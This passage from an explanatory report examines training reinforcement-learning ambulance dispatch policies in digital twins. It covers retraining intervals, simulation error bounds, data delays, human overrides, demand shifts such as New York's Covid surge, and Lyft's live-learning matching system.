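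Bathurst gives no results from the shadow. An earlier tool from the collaboration, which recommends a hospital for each patient, is already in wide use at the fire department. It shortened the journey to hospital by about a minute on average for the transports it affected. Choosing a hospital is a narrower decision than dispatch, however, and Bathurst does not attribute the gain to reinforcement learning.

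### How often to retrain

A digital twin becomes outdated as the city changes unless it is updated. Of the 22 systems in the survey by Liu and David, 11 updated their simulators automatically, nine never updated them, and two collected new data only when the agent needed it. Automatic updates suit emergency services better than collecting data on demand, because each call adds to the log without any experiment on patients.

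More frequent retraining is not always better. In the earlier example with two ambulances, the right choice depended on whether more than 60% of calls came from zone A. Suppose the true share is 70% and the two zones produce 20 calls a day. If operators refit the twin to the latest day alone, the observed share will fall below 60% by chance on about one day in nine, and the retrained policy will switch to the wrong ambulance. With five days of calls, this happens about 1% of the time. But if the true share suddenly drops to 50%, the five-day average takes about three days to fall below 60%.

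The best interval between updates depends on how many calls a service gets, how quickly conditions change and how long each new version takes to test. Operators can enter some changes in the twin the same day, such as the closure of a hospital's emergency department. *RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), a paper on telecommunications networks, recommends automating the update cycle and making it reproducible. This would also help an emergency service trace a bad decision back to the data and settings behind it.

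### Updating the forecast and planning afresh

A service can also update its forecasts continuously and do without a trained policy. Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch*, designed such a system for Nashville. They wanted to avoid the weeks of training that an earlier method needed, and the need to train again whenever a vehicle broke down or a depot moved. (Newer policies that take the list of working vehicles as an input can cope with some of these changes.)

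Their forecast estimates the time until the next accident in each area from the time of day, season, weather and recent accidents. When new accident reports arrive, the program adjusts the forecast's coefficients, β, in small steps:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha \nabla L(\beta, D')$$

D′ is the new data, L measures how well the model fits them, ∇L is the direction that improves the fit fastest, and α is the step size. The program stops when the fit no longer improves, usually in less than 2 seconds. In a test with weekly batches of data, the updated model predicted accidents better than a model trained only once.

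These updates use live data but require no exploration, because the program can learn about demand from observation alone. It would need trial dispatches only to learn the effects of choices that dispatchers do not normally make.

When an accident comes in, the planner generates ten possible sequences of future accidents. With most of the settings tested, it considers every responder that could arrive within 1.5 times the shortest response time, so if the nearest is 4 minutes away, it considers those up to 6 minutes away. It works out how each choice would affect response times along each sequence. After the first one or two future accidents, it assumes that the nearest unit is always sent. It then sends the responder that gives the lowest average response time across the ten sequences.

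Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated 1,386 traffic accidents from early 2017 and compared the planner with the nearest-unit rule. The last column below spreads the total saving over all the accidents:

| Responders | Accidents with a changed response time | Average saving on those | Average saving on all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (actual number) | 5 | 38.7 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 13 | 14 | 2.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
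| 6 | 99 | 15.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | 34.9 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

With the full fleet, planning ahead made almost no difference. But the test included only about 23 accidents a day, and real crews also answer other calls, so the smaller fleets may better represent a busy service. The researchers also chose the planner settings that saved the most time for each fleet size, which may overstate the benefit. Some people waited much longer than under the nearest-unit rule, including one who waited over 200 seconds more when there were 13 responders. The model also treated all accidents as equally severe.

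Each decision took less than 0.4 seconds, so the method is fast enough for dispatch. It still needs a good simulator, because the planner relies on the same kinds of travel-time and demand estimates as a trained agent. Unlike a trained agent, the planner can use a corrected estimate in its next decision without retraining.

### An example from the power grid

Grid operators have to keep voltages within a narrow range, and a local fault can spread into a blackout if nobody corrects it. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent called Grid Mind, trained to keep voltages in range by adjusting generators. It practised on thousands of simulated conditions in a standard test grid with 14 connection points. In this design, human operators check each suggestion before acting on it, and the agent continues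 to learn from the results. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presents the agent as an operators' assistant in the medium term and the core of an automated control system in the long term.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined early tests of a voltage-control agent and found that the simulated changes in electricity demand never produced low voltages. Every training case started with voltages that were too high, so the agent's good scores didn't show that it could correct low ones. An ambulance agent trained only on ordinary weeks would likewise be untested in a flood.

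State Grid, China's largest power company, installed a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu province in November 2019. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, report that the prototype received a snapshot of the grid every five minutes and calculated settings for 12 generators serving the city of Zhangjiagang. The team ran three training processes side by side and updated them twice a week, but did not compare this schedule with others.

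Over six weeks the system processed 7,249 snapshots and produced valid settings for 99.41% of them, failing on about one a day. In 1,019 snapshots the voltage was outside its limits, and the agent's settings fully corrected all but five. The settings also reduced the power lost in transmission by an average of 3.6%.

The team calculated these figures by feeding the agent's settings into the grid's simulation software, and its paper describes the results as numerical simulations using actual operating data. A pilot in which the agent's commands would directly switch equipment in a small zone was still under way. The prototype ran on live data in a working control centre, but the published results do not show that it controlled the city's grid.

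*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a prototype in a provincial control centre that is trained on historical snapshots and then updated periodically. The grid software checks each action against current conditions before anyone carries it out.

Checking decisions in a digital twin is harder for ambulance dispatch than for power grids. Grid software calculates the effect of a new generator setting from known physical laws, but no equation gives the time a crew needs to find a flat on the tenth floor. A dispatch twin could be used to reject an obviously bad decision, but its results would be much less certain for a close one.

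### Why keep trial and error out of the live service?

Agents make poor decisions while they learn. The Jiangsu agent performed poorly for its first 150 snapshots, which would have meant more than 12 hours of bad settings on the live grid. A service would normally train an agent in simulation before letting it learn live, so the start need not be that bad. But an agent that keeps exploring still takes some random actions, and some of those will be mistakes. In a late test of the 14-point grid, with the exploration rate set to one in a thousand, a random action caused a sudden drop in performance, and the agent needed several more steps to fix the voltages. At Austin's call volume, the same rate would mean a random dispatch about every three days.

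In a digital twin, the agent can try each of two ambulances on the same call and compare the results, which no real service can do. It can also practise on thousands of major accidents without hurting anyone. Because the released policy is frozen, the version used on live calls is the one that passed the tests.

Ong and colleagues support the case for simulation with the London Ambulance Service's 1992 computerised dispatch system, which the service abandoned after nine days. They point out that lives were at stake and there was no time to learn from failures. The system did not use reinforcement learning, but the same point applies to a learning agent.

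Training in the twin still leaves callers at some risk, because each new release is partly an experiment. A frozen policy can also preserve errors in the twin. If the twin overestimates how long ambulances take to cross a bridge, the policy will avoid the bridge, and the service will collect few new crossing times to correct the estimate. Live exploration would eventually reveal the mistake, but ordinary journeys, such as ambulances returning to base or moving non-urgent patients, might also reveal it if the service records them and adjusts for their slower driving.

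## Why can a policy that wins in the twin do worse in service?

A policy can win in the twin because it suits the twin's errors. In the example with two ambulances, suppose the twin puts the chance that the next call comes from zone A at 0.8, but it is really 0.5. The agent trains on the wrong figure and learns to send unit 2:

| Decision | Expected minutes in the twin | Expected minutes in service |
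|---|---|---|
| Send unit 1 (nearer) | 16 | 13 |
| Send unit 2 | 12 | 15 |

The learned choice saves 4 minutes across the two calls in the twin but adds 2 minutes in service. More training in the same twin would not help, because sending unit 2 is already the best choice there.

The size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the harm it does. If p is zone A's share of calls, sending unit 1 takes 8 + 10p minutes in total and sending unit 2 takes 20 − 10p, so unit 1 is the better choice when p is below 0.6 and unit 2 is better when p is above it. If the twin forecast a share of 0.8 and the true share were 0.62, the forecast would be wrong by 18 percentage points, but the agent would still choose correctly. If the forecast were 0.61 and the true share 0.59, the agent would choose wrongly, but the mistake would add only 0.2 minutes.

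A twin can get many things wrong besides demand. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences between simulation and reality by whether they affect what the agent observes, what its actions do, what happens next, or the reward. In dispatch, for example, the agent may receive a vehicle's position late, a crew may take a different vehicle from the one assigned, a journey may be slower than estimated from the map, and the reward may be based on response time instead of the patient's recovery.

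### How errors grow with the planning horizon

A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

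V is the policy's value in service, and V̂ is its value in the twin. ε_R is the twin's largest error in the expected reward for one decision. ε_T is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, summed over all possible outcomes. In the example, the forecast is 0.3 too high for zone A and 0.3 too low for zone B, so ε_T is 0.6. Half of that, 0.3, is the probability the twin places in zone A instead of zone B. Response times differ by 10 minutes between the zones, so the twin's estimate is off by 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, the gap between 12 and 15.

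The original bound is loose because it counts the same misplaced probability again at each step. Lobel and Parr proved a tighter one that no further argument can improve. With δ for half of ε_T, the share of the probability that the twin puts in the wrong place, it can be written as:

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma) + \gamma\delta}$$

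Suppose the twin gets every reward right but puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at each decision, so that δ is 0.01 and ε_T is 0.02. The agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions:

| Decisions ahead | Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

Lengthening the horizon from ten calls to 100 makes the tight bound about 60 times as large and raises it from 8% to 50% of the highest possible value. At Austin's call volume, ten calls come in over about 43 minutes and 100 over about seven hours.

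*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a model's errors in predicting rewards matter less than its errors in predicting the next state, because only the state-prediction term in the original bound on value error grows with the square of the horizon. A dispatch twin that predicts today's response times well could therefore still mislead an agent badly if it wrongly predicts where the ambulances will be afterwards.

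These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr reach their bound with an artificial pair of models. In one of them, a wrong step leads to a state that gives no reward and can't be left. An ambulance fleet usually recovers during a quiet hour, so the effects of dispatch errors probably fade. Nobody knows ε_T for a real city, so a service cannot use the lemma to certify a policy. Shortening the horizon would reduce the risk, but an agent that does not look ahead at all just sends the nearest unit.

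The possible loss doubles when the agent chooses its policy by training in the twin, because the twin can make the chosen policy look too good and the best policy look too bad. In the example, unit 2 looked 3 minutes too fast and unit 1 looked 3 minutes too slow. These errors added up to 6 minutes, more than unit 2's 4-minute lead in the twin, so unit 1 was really the faster unit and the service lost 2 minutes by sending unit 2.

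### Decisions missing from the records

The log records the decisions that dispatchers made. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma, which splits the error into the model's error on the recorded data and the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. A twin could therefore reproduce last year's response times exactly and still be wrong about a policy that dispatches differently. Analysts who replay past dispatches are testing the twin on the decisions it has the most data about.

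Analysts can make the agent cautious about decisions with little data behind them, an approach called pessimism. In a simple version, the agent ranks each unit u by its estimated journey time plus a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(u) = \hat{t}(u) + \kappa\,\sigma(u)$$

Here t̂ is the estimate, σ is its standard error and κ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose single journeys vary with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The log has 400 trips like the one unit 7 would make, and they average 8 minutes with a standard error of 0.2. It has only four like the one unit 3 would make, and they average 7 minutes with a standard error of 2. With κ at 1, unit 7 scores 8.2 and unit 3 scores 9, so the agent sends unit 7 even though unit 3 has the shorter estimate.

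If unit 3 would in fact take 7 minutes, the penalty makes the caller wait a minute longer. The service also gains no new record of unit 3's route, so the penalty stays in place. If κ is too large, the agent copies the dispatchers it was supposed to improve on, but if κ is too small, it relies on guesses. The service cannot choose κ from the records alone, because they lack the trips that would show whether the caution was necessary.

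### Errors that look like gains

Training also steers the agent towards choices that look better in the twin than they are. Suppose ten ambulances are all 8 minutes from a call, and the twin's estimates of their travel times have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The agent picks the ambulance with the lowest estimate, which will be about 6.5 minutes on average, but the ambulance takes 8. This happens even though the estimates are unbiased, because the lowest of the ten is usually too low.

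In this case the forecast gain is false, but the choice does no harm because all ten ambulances are equally far away. A repeated error is more serious. If the twin leaves out a level crossing that often closes, stations beyond it look well placed every day, and the agent learns to keep ambulances there.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation. They argue that average accuracy is the wrong goal, because a model can be 99% accurate and still fail on one event that the agent learns to bring about repeatedly. Developers of twins seem to test for average accuracy anyway. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) reviewed engineering twins in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* and found that developers commonly judge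 the fast approximate models inside twins on prediction accuracy and pay less attention to the resulting decisions. Developers also tend to test the parts of a twin separately, although errors can spread between them once they are combined.

A common defence is to train with an ensemble, a group of models fitted to different samples of the records. Their predictions mostly agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. The agent can either learn a policy that works reasonably well in all the models or be penalised for decisions on which their predictions differ. If five models predict 6, 7, 7, 8 and 12 minutes for the same journey, the average is 8, but a cautious agent might plan for 12.

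The models' predictions can also agree and all be wrong. If every model takes its roads from the same map, and that map omits the level crossing, even an ensemble of a hundred would show no disagreement about it. An ensemble can help find gaps in the data, but it is much less useful for finding things that all its models leave out.

Dann and colleagues propose to search for the exploitable errors directly. They set up a contest between the simulator and a policy whose only aim is to expose it:

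$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_{\pi}(M) - V_{\pi}(\hat{M}) \right|$$

The inner step looks for the policy π whose value V_π differs most between the real system M and the simulator M̂. The outer step corrects the simulator to shrink that difference, and the two steps repeat. The method ignores details that don't affect any policy's value, so a dispatch twin would not need to predict the caller's exact words if they made no difference to the response.

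On continuous control tasks, which are very different from dispatch, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most for decisions. Policies trained only in the corrected simulator came close to the best possible performance in the true environment. An emergency service would have difficulty getting the data for this correction. It would need to observe real outcomes under the policy that exposes the simulator's faults, and that policy may make dispatches that no responsible service would try on patients. Analysts could still use the method to list the decisions on which the twin seems least reliable, then ask crews about those routes.

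### Late and wrong vehicle data

In the twin, the agent usually receives each ambulance's exact location and whether it is free. In service, position reports arrive late or not at all, and a vehicle's recorded status often depends on a crew member pressing the right button.

The London Ambulance Service's dispatch system failed in October 1992. It did not use machine learning, but it depended on the same data a learned policy would need. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) attributes most of the wrong allocations to incorrect or missing vehicle positions and statuses. In the months before the failure, staff had worked with paper copies and corrected the system's errors by hand. On 26 October the service removed the paper, moved staff to unfamiliar positions in the control room and used only the ambulances the system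 proposed.

Vehicle data went wrong in many ways. Radio coverage had black spots, and the channels clogged when crews logged on at the start of a shift. Crews under pressure forgot to press status buttons or pressed them in the wrong order. Some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

At 7 a.m. there were few calls and staff could cope. As calls increased, so did the errors, and each effect made the others worse:

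- The system sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent one from further away than necessary, which left fewer for other calls.
- It put incidents that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list, and it produced warning messages faster than staff could clear them. The growing queues slowed the system down.
- Patients waited longer and rang again, so callers took longer to get through. The average time before somebody answered peaked at around 10 minutes.
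- Frustrated crews may have become less careful with the status buttons, which would have made the vehicle data worse still.

On both 26 and 27 October, the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for the month, so demand was not the cause. The software did not crash on those days, and the inquiry concluded that "the system did what it had been designed to do". The crash on 4 November came from a separate programming error. Bad data were only part of the trouble, because the service had not fully tested the software or trained all its staff, and it had too few people answering calls. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

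The inquiry considered London's vehicle-tracking equipment about as reliable as it could be in a large city, and concluded that the dispatch software should have been able to cope with occasional wrong positions. Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching*, describe one way to do that in factories, where dispatching means choosing which job a machine does next. They put a layer of software between the policy and the systems that carry out its decisions.

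The layer collects reports as they arrive. When a machine becomes idle, the layer takes a snapshot of the latest reports and keeps it fixed while the policy decides. If an important update arrives before the decision takes effect, the layer cancels the decision and takes a new snapshot. With a constant stream of updates, the layer could keep cancelling decisions forever. Hoss and Klarmann therefore suggest limiting which updates can cancel a decision and handing over to a simple rule or a human operator when necessary.

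The layer also limits the policy to a set of admissible actions:

$$J^{\text{cand}} = J^{\text{phys}} \cap J^{\text{sys}}$$

J^phys is the set of jobs that are physically possible, and J^sys is the set that the factory's planning systems allow. The policy can choose only jobs in both sets. Similarly, an ambulance dispatch policy could send only a vehicle that is in working order and near enough, and whose crew the dispatch system lists as on duty and unassigned.

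Finally, for each decision, the layer separately records what the policy intended, how the planning system responded, what physically happened, and whether a person stepped in. Analysts can then distinguish a bad decision from a good one made with missing data. For example, the error came from the policy if the snapshot already showed that a job was blocked, but from the data if the report of the blockage had not yet arrived.

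Hoss and Klarmann tested the layer in a simulated factory with one machine and two simple rules for choosing jobs, one based on due dates and the other on processing times. They did not test a learned policy. Each decision took effect 0.85 time units after the snapshot, and jobs took 3 to 8 units. The simulation blocked jobs at random through system faults, physical faults and human overrides. The researchers varied the delay before the policy could see a change and ran each condition 50 times. They measured how late jobs finished on average, with more weight on important jobs:

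| Delay before a change is visible (time units) | Average lateness without the layer | Average lateness with the layer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0 to 0.3 | 12.11 | 1.08 | 91% |
| Medium: 0.1 to 1.5 | 11.21 | 6.43 | 43% |
| High: 0.5 to 3.0 | 13.69 | 13.07 | 5% |

With medium delays, the layer reduced the number of decisions that turned out to be impossible from about 62 to 49 per run. It also prevented all of the decisions, about 16 per run, that had previously gone ahead even though the data already showed a problem. The machine completed as many jobs as before.

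The layer helped a great deal when updates arrived before the decision took effect, but hardly at all when they came later. An ambulance service with tracking delays of a few seconds could therefore benefit much more than one whose crews forget to report for ten minutes. Even a late update may be useful to dispatchers, though, because they can turn an ambulance round, whereas the simulated machine had to finish every job it started.

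The four-part record worked at every delay, and the layer could assign a cause to every failed decision. That would be harder in a real service, because the record would depend partly on crews pressing buttons, which proved unreliable in London.

Analysts can also put the delays into the twin, so the agent trains on the data a dispatcher would have instead of the true positions. They would have to decide how the delays behave. London's data got worse as the service got busier and as crews lost patience with the system. A twin that delays each report by a random amount, regardless of workload, would prepare the agent for ordinary radio trouble but not for a decline like London's.

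### When people override the advice

A human dispatcher who sees an idle ambulance 4 minutes from a patient may well send it, even if the policy recommends one 6 minutes away. If the twin is right about demand in the example, each override loses the 4 minutes that the policy would have saved over the two calls. A policy that dispatchers override half the time then delivers half its simulated benefit. The loss can be larger if the policy has already placed other ambulances on the assumption that the nearer one will stay where it is.

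Some overrides improve the decision. The dispatcher may have heard that a crew is about to finish its shift or that a road has flooded, and the data may not include this. After the failure of 26 and 27 October, London let local stations help choose vehicles again, and this semi-manual arrangement worked reasonably well until the crash a week later. Before this change, many staff had found the system too rigid and had tried to work around it, which South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry says caused further confusion.

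Overrides can also spoil the data for the next round of training. Suppose the policy recommends unit 2, which would take 6 minutes to arrive, but the dispatcher sends unit 1, which arrives in 4. If analysts match the policy's advice to the recorded response time, unit 2 will seem to take 4 minutes. They can avoid this mistake by keeping separate entries for the advice, the human intervention and the outcome, as in Hoss and Klarmann's record.

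A twin can include a model of dispatcher behavior, like the decision tree that Theeuwes and colleagues trained on past dispatches in the Netherlands. Such a model describes how dispatchers behaved under the old rules. If a new policy passes over the nearest ambulance more often, dispatchers will probably override it more often, at least until they trust it, and past records cannot show how many more overrides to expect.

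### When demand shifts

New York's first wave of Covid-19 shows how quickly calls can stop resembling the training data. Prezant, Lancet and colleagues (2020), in *System impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared the city's emergency medical calls in spring 2020 with those of a year earlier. On 30 March, the worst day, there were 6,527 calls, 60% more than on the same date in 2019. Over the month from 16 March, the number of calls that the service responded to rose by 24%, and the mix changed even more:

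| Type of call, 16 March to 15 April | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac and respiratory arrest | 1,989 | 6,416 | +223% |
| All respiratory calls | 10,480 | 26,192 | +150% |
| Psychiatric and drug-related calls | 21,522 | 15,145 | −30% |
| Blunt injuries | 21,190 | 14,555 | −31% |

The locations of emergencies also changed. *Simulating New York City Hospital Load Balancing During COVID-19* (Lelo de Larrea, Lam and colleagues, 2021) describes how the centres of Manhattan and Brooklyn lost their daytime workers and had fewer emergencies, while hospitals in outer residential areas soon had too many patients. An agent trained on 2019 records would have kept ambulances in the centres for daytime workers who were no longer there.

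The average response time reached 45 minutes on 30 March, 36 minutes longer than a year before. Over the whole month, the fire department's plans for prioritizing the most urgent patients limited their average delay to 3 extra minutes, compared with 11 for less urgent calls. These figures show how far conditions moved from anything in recent records, but not how a learned policy would have performed, since none was involved.

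Retraining on new data would have caused a different problem, because calls soon fell. The city received about 5,200 calls a day during the peak month, then about 3,350 a day over the next six and a half weeks, 20% fewer than in the same period of 2019. A twin refitted to the peak month would have overestimated later call volume by more than half. Records from elsewhere would not have been a safe substitute. *A Comparison of Emergency Medical Service (EMS) Utilization, Dispatches for Respiratory Complaints* reports that calls at first fell in Massachusetts, western Pennsylvania, northern California and parts of the Midwest. Some researchers conclude from shifts like these that a policy should learn in service, where new conditions appear immediately.

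Within the twin, the usual defence is domain randomisation, which here means looking for the policy with the best average result over many versions of the city:

$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi, \xi_i)$$

Here ξᵢ stands for the settings of version i, such as its demand and traffic, N is the number of versions and J, as before, is the expected discounted reward. A stricter alternative, robust training, looks for the policy with the best result in the worst version. Both depend on the range of settings that the analysts choose. In the two-ambulance example, suppose they vary zone A's share of calls evenly over a range:

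| Zone A's share in training | Average minutes, unit 1 / unit 2 | Worst-case minutes, unit 1 / unit 2 | Better choice by both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 14.5 / 13.5 | 16 / 15 | Unit 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 13.5 / 14.5 | 16 / 17 | Unit 1 |

If the true share is 0.5, only the wider range leads to the right decision, even though both ranges include 0.5. But if the true share is 0.8, the wider range leads to the wrong decision and loses 4 minutes.

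An agent can avoid part of this trade-off if its input includes recent calls. It can then learn to send unit 2 when most of them come from zone A and unit 1 otherwise. It still needs enough calls to detect the change, and its training must have covered similar changes. Varying New York's 2019 demand by 20% either way would not have covered the peak in late March or the threefold rise in cardiac arrests.

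A good average can also hide a breach of a safety limit. Suppose a service wants no more than 10% of urgent responses to be late, and a policy has 5%, 8% and 14% late in three versions of the city. The average is 9%, so the policy passes, but it will breach the limit if the real city resembles the third version. *SPiDR* (2025) addresses this problem in robotics by adding a penalty during training that grows with the disagreement between the randomised versions. If the penalty were half the gap between the best and worst versions, the policy above would score 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, which is over the limit, and the agent would have to find another policy.

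*SPiDR* has a mathematical guarantee of safety, but Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that it covers only the range of conditions the analysts assumed. They also note that the guarantee applies to the training method, so it cannot certify a particular policy in a particular city. They propose testing each policy on data from the real system before release.

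### When disasters are too rare

Even if the records include a disaster, an agent rewarded for a low average response time has little incentive to prepare for it. Suppose a flood occurs on one day in ten years, or about one day in 3,650, and brings three times the usual number of calls. A policy that saves 1 second per call on ordinary days but adds 10 minutes to every call during the flood would still lower the average, because it saves 3,649 seconds for every 1,800 it adds. The agent would therefore choose that policy.

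Analysts can replay the flood in training more often than it occurs, or change what the agent tries to maximise. The team behind New York's digital shadow is working on what Bathurst calls risk-averse optimisation, which looks for policies that avoid catastrophic failures as well as improving everyday performance. One way is to reward the agent for improving the slowest 5% of responses instead of the average. This usually makes responses slightly slower on ordinary days, and somebody has to decide how much slower is acceptable.

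A more basic problem is that the rest of the twin may become inaccurate during a disaster. Lelo de Larrea and colleagues built a simulator of New York's ambulance system and fed it real calls from the worst weeks of the pandemic, to test a rule that sends less critical patients to hospitals with more room. But the simulator drew the time crews spend at a hospital from the same range however full the hospital was, although the researchers acknowledge that the real time most likely depends on crowding. By default, ambulances also travelled in straight lines at constant speed. The fire department adopted the rule, and these simplifications may matter little when comparing ways to choose a hospital. But an agent that learned dispatch in such a simulator would dispatch as if ambulances returned from crowded hospitals sooner than they do.

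Analysts can invent more severe conditions. *Prediction-Enhanced Monte Carlo* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulated two hospitals, with a separate crisis setting that changes how ill the patients are. Diverting ambulances once a queue passed a threshold led to fewer simulated deaths than always using the nearest hospital, particularly in the crisis. That result depends on assumptions about how waiting affects survival, and a service would have little data to check those assumptions for a disaster it has not yet had.

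Disasters also change which decisions are possible. During the surge, New York's fire department transferred some less urgent callers to doctors by phone or video, reserved firefighters mainly for cardiac arrests, and brought in ambulances from other states. It averaged 556 ambulances in service at busy hours in the first half of April, compared with 468 in 2019. An agent can learn to use such options only if the twin's designers included them beforehand.

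## What is the case for live learning, and what has it achieved in ride-hailing?

An agent that learns in the live service can respond to new conditions without waiting for an updated twin. Lyft and DiDi have run ride-hailing systems that learn this way, and both reported gains over their earlier matching methods. But neither company published a live trial comparing this approach with periodic retraining. Their systems also learn from fares, which are quick to measure and closely tied to the purpose of the business. An emergency service has no reward that is both as quick to measure and as close to its purpose.

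### The argument that learning should never stop

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, criticise the usual practice of training an agent, freezing it and retraining it once its performance has dropped. They argue that four kinds of change make a frozen policy go stale. The dispatch examples here are illustrations:

- The agent's own decisions change its surroundings. If ambulances become slow to reach one district, people there may start driving to hospital themselves.
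- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as roadworks, winter or a hospital closure.
- The goals change, for instance when a government sets a new response-time target.
- Something happens that training never covered, such as a pandemic.

They argue that no finite period of training can prepare an agent for all of this, because the world is far more complex than anything the agent can represent. If no policy available to the agent is best in every situation, an agent that stops learning is left with a policy it could still improve. Behdin and colleagues adopt a 2023 definition, under which a problem requires continual learning if "the best agents never stop learning".

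Their argument covers only agents that still receive a reward after deployment, and only where that signal "exists and can be trusted". They also accept that some problems need no further learning. For example, one checkers program has solved the game, so more practice could not improve its results.

Some of the four kinds of change favour live learning more than others. A new target cannot be learned from the outcomes of old decisions, so somebody has to rewrite the reward. A retrained policy can then follow the new target as well as a live learner can. The first kind of change favours live learning only when people start to behave differently from the people in a frozen policy's training data. Behdin and colleagues give Lyft as an example of this first kind, because each match moves a driver and so alters the choices available later, but a frozen policy can allow for that if its input includes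 the drivers' locations.

The experimental support is modest. In one test that Behdin and colleagues cite, the environment switched between conditions, and an agent that kept learning did better than one whose learning faded out. In their own test, friction builds up in a simulated pendulum as it rusts, and the frozen policy fails while the continual learner keeps working. This is good evidence against never updating a policy, which hardly anyone recommends for a dispatch system, but it is little evidence of how a policy retrained every week would perform.

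### Is periodic retraining enough, and is a fixed policy safer?

Behdin and colleagues concede that retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people usually decide when to do it. The policy therefore performs below its best until somebody notices a problem and updates it. They would prefer the agent to decide when and how to change.

This reply is strongest where people know little about the environment, and its proponents' examples include exploring other planets. But emergency services often know about a change before it appears in the data. They can enter a planned hospital closure in the twin in advance, whereas a live learner without that information would have to infer it from later journeys. The reply is stronger for unannounced changes, such as a slow rise in evening calls from a growing suburb.

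Even then, the service could update its demand forecast and replan without learning from rewards, as the Nashville system did. Live learning from outcomes is most useful when the effect of a decision has changed in ways ordinary records do not show.

Retraining at short intervals also comes close to live learning. One of the paper's success stories is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a new model, collect programmers' reactions and train the next one in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Programmers saw 21% fewer suggestions and accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But each model stays fixed until the next release, so this is still periodic retraining. A dispatch service could also shorten its retraining interval, as long as it still had time to test each version.

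Behdin and colleagues argue that thorough testing does not necessarily make a fixed policy safer than one that learns live, because the tests stop being valid as the world changes. The policy then either becomes unsafe or needs human intervention, which has risks of its own. They also point to a large body of research on safe reinforcement learning.

They are right that passing a test in January does not make a policy safe in July. But the reply compares a live learner with a neglected fixed policy. A service would more likely monitor its fixed policy, retrain it and keep a fallback rule ready, and Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring and fallback policies for live learners too. Even when both have the same precautions, a sudden drop in performance is easier to diagnose with a fixed policy, because engineers know the policy has not changed. With a live learner, they have to work out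 whether the city, the policy or both changed.

### How Lyft's system learns

Lyft began its project in early 2020, when Covid-19 had disrupted the demand for rides and the supply of drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting system, which learns the value of an available driver at each place and time. That value is the money an average driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that starting point is $225.

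Every few seconds, the system goes through four steps:

1. It gathers the riders who are waiting and the drivers who are available.
2. It scores each possible match by adding the fare to the value of the place where the trip ends, then subtracting the value of the place where the driver is now. The value at the destination counts for a little less if the trip is long, and the score also allows for the chance of a cancellation.
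3. A standard matching algorithm picks the set of matches with the highest total score, giving each driver at most one rider.
4. The system uses the matches it has just made to correct its values.

The correction is the temporal difference update given earlier, except that the discount now depends on the length of the trip:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

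Here, s is the driver's current place and time, s′ is the destination, r is the fare, and d is how long the trip takes. The discount factor γ and step size α work as before.

Suppose a rider wants a 40-minute trip to San Francisco that pays $45. Drivers there can expect to earn $220, which the discount reduces to $209. Two drivers are equally close to the rider. Driver A is in a busy part of Oakland with a value of $225, and driver B is in a quiet district with a value of $190. The match scores 45 + 209 − 225 = $29 for driver A and 45 + 209 − 190 = $64 for driver B, so driver B gets the trip. With a step size of 0.1, the value of the quiet district then rises by a tenth of $64, from $190 to $196.40.

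Driver A stays idle and earns nothing in this round. The same formula, with a fare of zero and a wait of four seconds, lowers the value of driver A's area by about a fifth of a cent. If many drivers stand idle there for an hour, the reductions add up and the system starts treating the area as less valuable. (Keeping driver A in the busy area follows the same logic as holding back unit 1 in the two-ambulance example.)

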